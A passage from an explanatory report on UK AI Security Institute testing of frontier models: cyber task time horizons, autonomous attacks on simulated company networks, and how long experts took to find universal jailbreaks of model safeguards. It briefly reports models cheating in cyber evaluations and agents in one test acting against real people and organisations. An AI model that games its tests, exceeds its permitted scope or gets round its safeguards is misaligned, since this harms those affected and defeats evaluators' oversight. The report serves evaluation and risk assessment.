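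Repeating the trial could also change how experts judge the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the 2025 result and one another's predictions. They expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be twice as high if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

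## Cyber and software tasks measured by how long they take a person

Hacking and programming are done on a computer, so the institute can give an agent a whole task and see whether it finishes, without months of laboratory sessions. It often rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person would need to do it. In early 2023, the best models could do tasks that would take a person a few minutes, and by 2026 they could do tasks that would take several hours. The more recent figures depend heavily on how much computing the institute lets a model use.

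### School and university puzzles in 2024

Many of the cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text (the flag). The string is the same every time, so a computer can mark the answer.

In April 2024 the AI Security Institute gave the five anonymised models 83 public challenges for high-school students, 12 for university students and the ten private ones it had written itself. The best models solved more than half of the high-school set. On the university set they could sometimes reverse engineer a file (work out what it does without the original code), but they made no progress on the other kinds of problem. Models did about as well on the private challenges, so they probably hadn't just memorised published solutions, although ten challenges is a small sample.

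Each model had three attempts at a challenge and passed if one succeeded. A model with a 21% chance of success on each attempt would therefore pass 51% of the challenges (1 − 0.79³). The institute's later reports mostly average over all attempts, so readers can't compare the 2024 scores directly with later ones.

The short software tasks, such as fixing a fault on a Linux machine, would take an expert less than an hour. The long ones, such as building a web app, could take four to 20 hours. Purple and Blue completed 20% to 40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones, though some attempts reached early milestones. Green completed less than 10% of the short tasks.

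On short tasks, the agents often made small slips, such as syntax errors. On long tasks, they started with good plans but didn't test their work enough or failed to correct early mistakes. Sometimes an agent wrongly treated part of the job as finished.

### Apprentice and expert tasks in 2025

The institute later sorted its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives the definitions and the number of tasks at each level in the 70-task set that the institute uses for comparisons over time:

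| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

In late 2023, models succeeded less than 9% of the time on apprentice tasks. In its Trends Report of December 2025, the AI Security Institute reported that the best models succeeded 50% of the time. It had also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert task. The comparison set had only eight expert tasks, so that model may have completed only one or two. The apprentice and expert labels are also approximate, since the Trends Report in one place defined an apprentice as someone with less than a year's experience.

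Models were soon able to complete expert tasks. gentic.news' *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds* reports the institute's figures from spring 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap between the top two is too small to tell which was better.

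Software results improved at a similar pace. In late 2023 the best models completed less than 5% of the institute's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed over 40%. These were well-scoped tasks, in which the agent knew from the start what it had to produce.

Some of the progress in agents came from better scaffolds. The institute compared the best model in a basic scaffold with the best agent anyone had built on SWE-bench, a public set of software problems. In late 2024 the better scaffolds raised average success by almost 40%. The gap had narrowed by late 2025, perhaps only because both kinds of agent were running out of unsolved problems.

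The institute also spent two weeks improving its own cyber scaffold, mainly by changing the model's instructions and tools. The same model gained nearly ten percentage points and needed only about 13% as many tokens as before to reach a 25% success rate. According to the text of the Trends Report, this gain was on the "development set", the tasks used for tuning, so it might be smaller on new tasks.

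### How to calculate a time horizon

A success rate depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks in the set. A time horizon instead gives the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes half the time. The institute took the method from METR. It works like this:

1. Experts estimate how long each task would take a skilled person, or the researchers time people doing it.
2. The model attempts each task several times.
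3. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the results, with success falling as tasks get longer.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A simple version of the curve is p(h) = 1 / (1 + (h/H)^k). Here p is the chance of success on a task of length h, and k controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When h equals H, p is one half, so H is the time horizon.

A one-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works. The model may still fail at shorter tasks. The horizon is shorter for a higher success rate. If k is 1, the model reaches 80% success only on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon.

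To measure progress, researchers plot the horizons of the best models against time and fit an exponential curve:

L(t) = L₀ × 2^(t/T)

L₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then and T is the doubling time. The Trends Report put T at roughly eight months for cyber tasks. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 12 over the roughly 29 months from early 2023 to mid-2025 (2^(29/8) = 12.3). A one-hour horizon in mid-2025 therefore implies a horizon of about five minutes in early 2023. This fits the institute's description of a rise from under ten minutes to over an hour. The institute called eight months an upper bound, so the horizon may have been doubling faster.

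### The faster estimates of 2026

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gave a much shorter doubling time. It reported that the institute's researchers had estimated in February that the cyber horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate the horizon grows 5.9-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months.

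The new estimate used an 80% success rate and allowed each attempt 2.5 million tokens. The researchers had timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had an estimated horizon of 16 minutes under these conditions.

The eight-month and 4.7-month estimates come from trends that start at different times, so the change does not mean that progress sped up that much over one winter. The trend in the Trends Report went back to early 2023, while the new one starts with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If progress sped up at that point, the older estimate averaged a slower period with a faster one. The new estimate uses few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

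Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. The suite had six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once the researchers removed the token limit. The models failed too rarely to show at what task length their success falls off, so their time horizons had no clear upper bound. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

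Other task sets give similar rates. The institute used METR's results on software tasks to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, ran its own study of offensive cyber tasks with ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

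This agreement makes it unlikely that the trend comes from a quirk of the institute's puzzles. It is weaker evidence that the method is sound, because all three groups use the same one, METR's.

### How the token limit changes the trend

The limit of 2.5 million tokens makes models easier to compare, but it lowers their scores. In March 2026 the institute and Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study of much larger token budgets. The institute allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and gave the agents a tool for condensing their history so they could keep track of a long attempt. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

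Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each equal gain cost twice as much as the last. AISI gave the example of a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens, which might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of some 4.6 doublings. Still, the average attempt in the study cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. An attacker with one target could easily afford that, but a testing body has to pay it several times over for each of many tasks.

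Irregular divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success falls at first as the budget grows, then rises when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong, so spending more eventually stops making sense.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, extended the work to other fields. Increasing the token budget from 1 million to 10 million raised performance on public software tests by about 25%. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model levelled off within its usual budget. The institute's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They warn that a low score on a tight budget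 may reflect the test more than the model.

The limit also affects the doubling time, because longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, the researchers took the successful attempt by any agent that used the fewest tokens. Each time the length of the task for a person doubled, the tokens needed rose by a factor of between 1.6 and 2, depending on the set of tasks.

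A fixed token limit therefore cuts off attempts at the longest tasks first. This makes little difference to an old model that would have failed them anyway, but a new model might have succeeded with more tokens. The limit lowers the newest models' scores the most, so progress looks slower than it would with a larger budget.

Raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the 80% horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If that slope is measured on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling is a straight line, the doubling time shrinks by a factor of 1.6, so 4.7 months would become about 2.9. The institute did not publish the 2.9-month figure, and the doubling time for the past year alone may not have been exactly 4.7 months at the lower budget.

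The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it is longer than the longest task in the suite as of May, so it comes from extending the curve beyond the data. In May, AISI had also said that success rates without the limit were too high for it to calculate a horizon. The later study used a penalised fit, a statistical method that pulls the curve away from extreme values, and the estimate depends on how strong that pull is.

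I would trust the low-budget trend more for comparing models, and the high-budget results more for judging what a well-funded attacker could do. Neither gives a doubling time that holds for every budget.

Large token budgets also make testing expensive. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run, or up to 27 billion tokens for one model. The paper reports that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell one generation of models from the next, but it was still hard to predict which new tasks the next generation would solve.

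### How far open-weight models are behind

The developer of a closed model can monitor its users and block some of them, but nobody can do this for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Defenders therefore have time to prepare between when a closed model gains an ability and when an open-weight model matches it.

The institute measured this delay in July 2026 by finding closed models that scored about the same as each open-weight model and comparing release dates. On the 70 cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the institute's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind, so AISI gave the overall delay as 4 to 7 months. The delay had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

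The same closed models remained the closest matches with 50 million tokens and a larger set of 96 tasks, so the token limit does not explain this result. The researchers did not tune their setup for the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The open-weight models were cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

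A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability if the best models have just improved sharply. The closed models in these matches all came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a better idea of the gap to the newest models. The institute did this assessment with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shortly before the planned release of the weights.

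The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets credit for the stages it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The assessment was preliminary and did not express the gap in months.

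The next major open-weight model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, narrowed that gap. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete attacks on its own. They published this five months after their employer, Anthropic, announced Mythos Preview as the first model with that ability. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, but an outside estimate points to a similar delay. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

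Estimates of how far a model is behind the frontier can differ by months depending on the tests used. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind in overall capability, while the institute put it five months behind on cyber tasks. About half a year is a reasonable summary, and a more precise figure would be misleading.

### Weaknesses of the time horizon

Many of the task lengths are experts' estimates. If the experts overestimated every task by the same proportion, the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would be right. The doubling time would be wrong if the overestimate grew with the length of the task. For example, if each tenfold increase in true length raised the ratio of estimated to true length by 58%, a measured doubling time of 4.7 months would correspond to a true one of about 5.6 months. The institute can't rule out this kind of error because it has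 few timed results for its six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

Six tasks is also a very small sample. A different six might have included one that the models found hard, which would have changed the top of the trend.

Models are also more uneven than a single number can show. They fail at some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows the same unevenness in its challenges on individual skills, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in two categories, including finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% in evasion, almost the same as the model before it.

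A test can't measure further improvement once a model scores 100% on it. METR (2026) argues that comparing models with people helps researchers generalise to new tasks, but that many benchmarks that make this comparison stop being useful as models get very good.

The most serious objection is that the problems are more clearly defined than real attacks. A capture-the-flag challenge has a solution, and the player knows when they have found it. Someone attacking a real company may not know whether there is a way in, and defenders may notice the attempt. The challenges also give an agent clear feedback, which helps it use a large budget well. Some successes may not be genuine, since the AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

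These faults make the models look better than they would in messier work, while the token limit and simple scaffold make them look worse. The size of each effect is unknown, so a two-hour horizon on these puzzles can't be converted into hours of real hacking. The rise in the horizon is much better supported than its exact length, because it appears in several sets of tasks and at every token limit the institute tried.

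## Attacks on simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which an agent can carry out a whole attack, from exploring the network to taking control of the target. On the range the institute used in 2025, models mostly reached only the first of nine flags. In April 2026, a model completed one of the institute's ranges for the first time. By December, two OpenAI models had taken over a much better protected network in every run that finished.

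### What a range adds to single puzzles

Most of the institute's puzzles test one skill at a time, but an attack on a company takes dozens of steps on several machines. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) estimates that such an attack can occupy human experts for hours, days or weeks. The agent has to work out what is on the network, plan a way through it, remember what it learned on one machine for use on another, and give up on approaches that aren't working.

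Reliability matters far more when an attack has many steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right. It will complete all of them 3.4% of the time (0.9³²). If the agent notices each failure and gets one more try with the same odds, it succeeds at 99% of the steps and completes the attack about 72% of the time. Real steps are not independent, since a single hard one can stop every attempt, but the example shows how a modest improvement in recovering from errors can greatly increase how often a model completes an attack.

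The institute's best-known range is The Last Ones, a simulated company network that is small and weakly defended. McFadyen and colleagues describe the agent's task as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. An agent can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit the institute usually sets when comparing puzzle scores. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't measure whether it can break in from outside.

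The institute reports both the share of attempts that succeed and the average number of steps completed. The average shows progress among models that never finish, but it can make a model look closer to success than it is. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), OpenAI instead counts a model as passing each of its 15 internal ranges if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model with a 30% chance per attempt would almost always pass such a test (1 − 0.7¹⁶ = 99.7%), whereas the institute would report a 30% success rate.

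A simulation should also keep real people safe, but in the summer of 2026 agents in one of the institute's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations.

### From partial attacks to complete ones

In March 2026 the institute published a study of seven models on two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. No model completed either range. The best was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones over ten attempts.

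The institute gave four of the newer models only five attempts each at the full budget of 100 million tokens, and it limited the two oldest, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, to 10 million tokens per attempt. The lower limit probably made little difference for GPT-4o, whose progress had clearly stopped well before that point, according to Epoch AI.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The three successes account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. That is only slightly better than Opus 4.6's average, so most of the improvement came from the three complete runs.

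Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower at first. AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

AISI then received a newer version of the same model and reported in May that this version had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement on The Last Ones precisely. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between three and six successes would appear in more than a third of such comparisons. But no model had completed Cooling Tower before, so the newer version probably was better.

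The difference between versions caused some confusion about what the April results meant. Epoch AI explains that the results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, while Anthropic gave the stronger version to companies that month so that they could secure their software. The institute's first published figures therefore understated the capabilities of the model that people outside Anthropic were using.

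OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones. Digital Today reported the institute's first result as two successes in ten attempts. In May the institute gave the figure as three in ten, without explaining the change. Neither figure shows a clear difference between GPT-5.5 and the early Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute thinks cyber attack abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomous work. If so, a developer could unintentionally produce a model that is good at attacking networks.

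| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
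| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Both spring ranges were easier to attack because they had no defensive software, no one trying to stop the attack, and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, and planned harder ranges to test this.

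### Zero Energy

The institute published the results from its hardest range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a test of whether a model can find and use a way into a company network when nobody has deliberately planted one. In the earlier ranges, the designers had arranged a sequence of weaknesses for the agent to discover.

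The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the American security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security, helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and endpoint protection software, which watches individual machines for malicious activity.

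The agents started on a machine that could reach the network, but they had no login for any of the company's Windows systems. The institute told them to gain administrative control of the research section and gave them no other guidance. Of the three OpenAI models it tested, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

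Twelve successes in 12 attempts make a true success rate below about 78% unlikely, since a model with that rate would succeed 12 times in a row only 5% of the time, but they do not prove that a model always succeeds. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is slightly less certain because it leaves out unfinished runs. If a run stopped for reasons connected with how the attack was going, leaving it out would overstate the model's success rate, although counting one such run as a failure would still give 92%.

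A typical success was cheap. These are the medians from the institute's technical report, as Zorz gives them:

| Model | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The newer model was therefore more than 60% faster and cheaper. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million the institute allowed for each attempt on the much weaker network in April.

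Many news reports led with a time shorter than the median. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) gave a time of just over five hours. That was the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The median run took almost three times as long.

The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. Twelve runs of this length would not fit into four days one after another, so some must have overlapped. An attacker with enough money could also run many attacks in parallel.

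The models succeeded by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. The institute had not seen this on its earlier ranges, perhaps partly because a planted weakness gives an agent less reason to do original research. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

### How much the caveats matter

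The institute ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, so the results apply to someone who has got past OpenAI's protections, not to an ordinary customer. The results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk.

Safeguards on closed models also offer only temporary protection, because open-weight models may later gain the same abilities. On the institute's earlier ranges, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind closed models. GPT-6 Astra was in use by September 2026, so if the same lag held on Zero Energy, an open-weight model could match it there around spring 2027. This is a rough projection from easier tests, and the lag could be longer for original security research.

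A more serious limit is that neither people nor AI systems responded to alerts. Zero Energy had automatic endpoint protection but no security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks in a large company. The median attack lasted 15.4 hours, so a competent team might have noticed the agent and cut it off. Irregular's tests give some evidence that stealth is a weakness of these models, since GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evasion than GPT-5.6 Sol.

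The lack of defenders weakens any claim that the models could take over a company with a good security team. It matters much less for an organisation that has nobody watching its network at night or ignores most of its alerts.

The institute also made a mistake in setting up the range. The agents were supposed to break into the company's outward-facing systems first, but a router fault let them reach protected internal systems from their starting machine. Zero Energy therefore can't show that a model could break into such a company from the internet. The same limit applies to The Last Ones, where the agents had internal access from the start.

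The fault explains at most part of the result, because the agents still had to get from those internal connections to administrative control. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage in its runs, the fault also does not explain the difference between the models. Real companies misconfigure their routers too, so some networks are likely to be this exposed, but the test still should not be treated as if it had worked as planned. Measuring how much the fault helped the agents would require repeating the test with it corrected.

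Some ordinary protections were missing too. The institute turned off virtualisation-based security, a set of Windows features that isolates sensitive parts of the system, because it did not work well on the simulated machines. That included Credential Guard, which protects stored login details. The machines' software updates also dated from before September 2026, although the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. These gaps weaken the case for calling the network fully hardened. Many real companies fall behind on updates or leave protections switched off, so the result may still apply to them.

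Zero Energy's network was small and had no cloud services, which the institute called unusual for a modern organisation. It is hard to tell whether the differences from a real company's network made the agents' task easier or harder. The agents did not face the security controls that cloud providers add, but they also had no real users or old, neglected systems to exploit, which give attackers extra ways into most companies. An agent that succeeds here might do better on a large, badly kept network and worse on a well-run one that relies on the cloud.

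Administrative control of one section is also a narrow goal. An attacker who wanted to steal research or disrupt the business would have more to do afterwards, although much of it might be easy with that level of control.

Other features of the test probably made the models look weaker than they are. The institute noted that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human directing the agent could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A skilled criminal working with GPT-6.2 Astra might do better than either would alone, and could step in when the model was about to fail.

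### Disagreement over what the ranges show

Much of the published argument about the ranges concerns Mythos Preview, because the Zero Energy results are recent. Sceptics noted that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests and that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI examined this objection in June 2026 and found that some people had compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview, and that many of the tests were too easy to separate the two models.

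Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber tests into one index. On this index, the newer version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The index includes the institute's puzzles and ranges, so it does not independently confirm the institute's findings. Epoch AI lists the ranges among the tests that contributed most to Mythos Preview's improvement.

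The sceptics had a better case about Mythos Preview's ability to find unknown flaws in software. The model was clearly better than earlier ones at turning a known flaw into a working attack, but Epoch AI was less sure that it was much better at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's findings in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, were one minor flaw and four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model had done better than earlier AI tools.

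This is a good reason to be cautious about the results from the spring ranges, where the designers had planted weaknesses for the agent to find. The objection applies less to Zero Energy, whose designers had tried to leave no way in. Still, a new company network is a different target from a program that experts have searched for years, so success on one does not imply success on the other.

Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with the institute's assessment, but both could be right because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero Energy was hardened by comparison with The Last Ones, but it lacked some Windows protections and had a faulty router. Neither the December result nor Irregular's tests show that every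 well-protected network is vulnerable.

Other commentators drew broader conclusions from the April results than the institute had. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) highlighted an argument by the writer Drew Breunig. Because Mythos Preview kept making progress as the institute let it use more tokens, Breunig suggested that the owner of a system might have to spend more on finding its flaws than attackers would spend on exploiting them.

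The token results support part of this argument, and the institute expected further gains beyond 100 million tokens. But Zero Energy suggests that the choice of model can matter more than the budget. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 for a task that cost GPT-6 Astra $429, and GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it. A defender who spends heavily on an old model may therefore lose to an attacker who spends little on a new one. Defenders can also disconnect a machine or remove a system they no longer need, an advantage that Breunig's equation leaves out.

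In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, the NCSC agreed with those who took the Zero Energy results seriously. The real attacks it was seeing were less sophisticated. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that a week earlier the NCSC had described a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. AI made these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses.

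For many organisations, The Last Ones may be the more relevant test of the immediate danger, because it measures how well a model can exploit weak security that already exists. Zero Energy is better evidence of what could happen if attackers get models that are as capable as the Astra models but have no safeguards.

A model that succeeds every time on Zero Energy can improve on that range only by becoming faster or cheaper, so the institute will need another range to measure further progress. In April the institute said that its future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. These would test whether a model can avoid detection, or continue its attack after defenders have found it.

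## How hard it is to get past the safeguards of released models

The Zero Energy results apply only to someone who has got past the models' safeguards, so the risk also depends on how hard that is. By December 2025 the institute had got past the safeguards of every system it had tried. Its experts still needed only minutes for some models, but hours for the best-defended ones.

### The tests of May 2024

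In its first published tests, the institute asked the models openly harmful questions. Some came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the rest were private questions about information that hardly anyone would need for a harmless purpose. The researchers asked the questions both plainly and with a jailbreak, an input meant to make a model answer a request that its safeguards should block.

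The researchers tested each model with its own single attack, which they tuned on a small set of questions and measured on different ones. The attacks were fairly simple and needed no special access to the models. The researchers used an automated grader, with some help from human experts, to decide whether the model had complied.

The AI Security Institute reported results for four of the five anonymised models, all but Yellow. Without an attack, most rarely complied, though Green complied on 28% of the private questions. With an attack, each of the four complied at least once in five tries on almost every question.

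Allowing five tries raises the success rate, as three attempts did for the security puzzles. If the tries are independent, a model that complies half the time will comply at least once on 97% of the questions (1 − 0.5⁵), and one that complies 20% of the time will do so on 67%. Real tries are not fully independent, because some questions are harder than others. Counting the best of five makes sense when an attacker can keep asking, but the result does not mean that the models complied nearly every time.

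The researchers also checked whether the attacks made the answers worse. The harmful questions had no agreed correct answers, so they compared the models' scores on harmless questions about similar subjects, with and without the attack. The scores did not drop substantially, so the models could probably give correct answers to the harmful questions too, but the researchers did not test this directly.

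The institute concluded that the models were "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* described them as four of the most used chatbots, but the institute had said only that major companies had released them and that the public was already using them.

### From success or failure to hours of work

In its Trends Report of December 2025, the AI Security Institute made the stronger claim that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests to the same model. Answers obtained with these jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

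The 2024 tests support part of this claim for the four earlier models. A single attack on each model worked on nearly all the questions that the researchers had not used for tuning, which nearly meets the definition of a universal jailbreak. But the attacks needed up to five tries per question, whereas the 2025 jailbreaks extracted information reliably.

In its 2024 tests, the institute also asked the models only separate questions. It listed longer tasks, and layers of protection outside the model, as things it still had to study. Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the group that attacks safeguards), reserves the term "universal jailbreak" in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) for attacks that let someone carry out a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. The 2024 results therefore show that the models' refusals were weak, but not that anyone had a universal jailbreak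 in this stricter sense.

If every test ends in a jailbreak, recording only success or failure doesn't show which safeguards are better. The institute therefore began to report how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak. In its best-known comparison, the institute used requests about biological misuse to attack two leading models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

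The two times measure different kinds of work. For the first model, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. The second model required a new attack, which took seven hours to find. An attacker does not have to repeat that work for each harmful request, and another person might be able to use the same attack in minutes unless the developer has fixed the weakness.

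Davies calls the time it takes to break a model's safeguards "a pretty rough metric", and his team is working on better ones. A single search can end early through luck, and a different expert might take much longer. Davies also said that his team developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. If a more skilled team needs longer to break a newer model, the increase in time understates how much the safeguards have improved.

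Another difficulty is that the institute's experts often have help that a criminal would not. When the institute tested OpenAI's biology safeguards, the company provided unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with certain protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the program that monitored the model, and turned off some protections so that they could examine others separately. Without this help, an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer. The institute expected a novice to need far longer than its expert did to develop an attack like the one on the second model.

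### Why two models do not make a trend

The 40-fold difference shows that a developer can make a model much harder to jailbreak, at least for one topic, but not that safeguards in general became 40 times stronger in six months. The institute presented the comparison as an example of progress in certain systems, but some coverage made it sound broader. Computer Weekly reported that the time had risen from minutes to several hours "across multiple model generations", although the published comparison includes only two models.

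The institute did not name the two models in the 40-fold comparison, so readers cannot tell whether the same company made both. Davies found that, among the latest models at the end of 2025, one developer's took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and another's about five hours. If the two models came from companies whose safeguards differed that much, the choice of company could account for a factor of ten, leaving a factor of only about four for progress over time.

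The UK government wrote that "huge strides are being made" in safeguards, but acknowledged that every system could still be bypassed in some way and that protection varied between companies. That is a fair description of the best systems. Testing several models from each developer, with the same topics, level of access and amount of expert time, would give more convincing evidence of the trend.

### Differences between developers, topics and open-weight models

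The institute's other comparisons help to explain why people disagree about how easy jailbreaking is. These are the approximate times that the institute and Davies gave in December 2025:

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
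| One model, other harmful topics compared with biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |

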